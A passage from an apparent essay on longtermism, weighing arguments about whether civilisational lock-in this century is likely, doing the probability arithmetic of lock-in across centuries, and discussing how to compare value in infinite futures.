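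Ngo thought lock-in this century was less likely than Karnofsky did. He had seen persuasive arguments for particular scenarios, such as the one about digital people, but not for lock-in in general. Karnofsky answered that he didn't want his whole case to depend on lock-in, but he thought the possibility was too important to leave out.

Patel replies that change prevents lock-in, even in his simmer scenario. He points out that the printing press helped cause wars, revolutions and new religious movements, and he expects fifty more inventions as big as that. He doubts that any civilisation could stay the same through them all. He considers the objection that a powerful AI might impose a lock-in anyway, but says that such an AI would also raise the growth rate, which would make this an explosion rather than a simmer.

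This is a good reason to expect rulers to have trouble holding on to power while technology changes. But a government could welcome new technology and still decide who may use it, and some inventions, such as better surveillance, would help it keep power. Patel's argument also needs more than a low chance of lock-in. If the chance stayed at 0.1% a century, lock-in would be 63% likely within a thousand centuries and certain in the long run. A civilisation would have a chance of avoiding lock-in forever only if the risks from each century added up to a finite total, as with extinction.

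Tabarrok could use the same arithmetic to argue against lock-in. For rulers to stay in control forever, their chances of losing control in each century must also add up to a finite number. If the chance were 1% in every century, their rule would last a hundred centuries on average and would be certain to end. The notes on MacAskill's paper suggest a similar, softer kind of lock-in that ends after a moderate time on a cosmic scale. If civilisation survived, an endless future could contain infinitely many periods of freedom and infinitely many of stagnation, and no single century would settle everything. This future is probably the most favourable one for the shared-distinction argument, though it still requires the risk of extinction to fall fast enough.

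Deutsch's fallibilism gives a reason to expect lock-in to fail. A civilisation that stopped people from criticising its values couldn't correct the mistakes in them, and would eventually meet a problem it couldn't solve. But lock-in might then end in extinction instead of freedom. Static societies also lasted for most of human history, by Deutsch's account. And if progress depends on people's freedom to find and correct errors, permanently losing that freedom would be an error nobody could correct. The first century in which that loss was possible would be unusually important even if Deutsch is right about everything else.

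### Comparing futures that never end

If the future is infinite, it is hard to say how much more one century matters than another. In a finite history, people who live earlier have more people after them to affect. MacAskill thinks this makes little difference, because the first person has only about twice as many successors as the person in the middle. In an infinite history, simply counting successors gives earlier people no advantage, because everyone has infinitely many.

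Adding up value leads to the same difficulty. Suppose every century contains five units of value, forever. The total is infinite whether people raise this century's value to six units or lower it to one. Someone who compared only the totals would have to conclude that nothing anyone did could make the world better or worse.

Comparing the two futures century by century gives a more sensible answer. They differ only in this century, by five units, so the first is five units better. The method can also compare some permanent changes. If people in room 3 of the infinity hotel and people in room 10³⁶ could each add one unit to every century from then on, both would add an infinite amount. But the earlier change would also benefit the centuries between the two, so it is better by about 10³⁶ units.

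We could also divide the gains instead of subtracting them. As more centuries pass, the total gain from the earlier change divided by the total gain from the later one approaches 1. Room 3 is vastly more important than room 10³⁶ in absolute terms, but the proportional difference between them approaches zero. Karnofsky could point to the absolute difference and Tabarrok to the ratio, and we can't tell from the mathematics which of the two measures importance.

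Some comparisons have no clear answer. Suppose an action adds one unit in every odd-numbered century and removes one in every even-numbered century. The running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If we instead count two odd-numbered centuries for every even-numbered one, the total grows without limit, although the future is the same. Counting in chronological order seems natural on a single planet, but a civilisation spread across a galaxy has no single order to use, because relativity implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events came first.

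*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) argues that a similar difficulty arises even if infinite value is impossible, or if people ignore infinite outcomes when making decisions. Suppose, for example, that civilisation has a 1/2 chance of lasting two centuries, a 1/4 chance of lasting four, a 1/8 chance of lasting eight, and so on. It is certain to end, but each possibility adds one century to its expected length, which is therefore infinite. One response is to give less weight to tiny chances of enormous gains. The paper discusses risk-sensitive theories of this kind but does not endorse them.

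Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson are more hopeful about ordinary choices. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (2023) argues that there are reasonable ways to add up value even when the future is infinite. On many of these, people who can predictably affect only a finite part of an infinite universe can reason as though only that part existed. That would be enough for someone whose actions make a difference for a million years and then stop having effects.

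Tarsney and Wilkinson also say that serious problems remain when an action would have predictable infinite effects. They consider such cases improbable but not impossible. If expansion is endless, preventing extinction or a permanent lock-in would be such a case.
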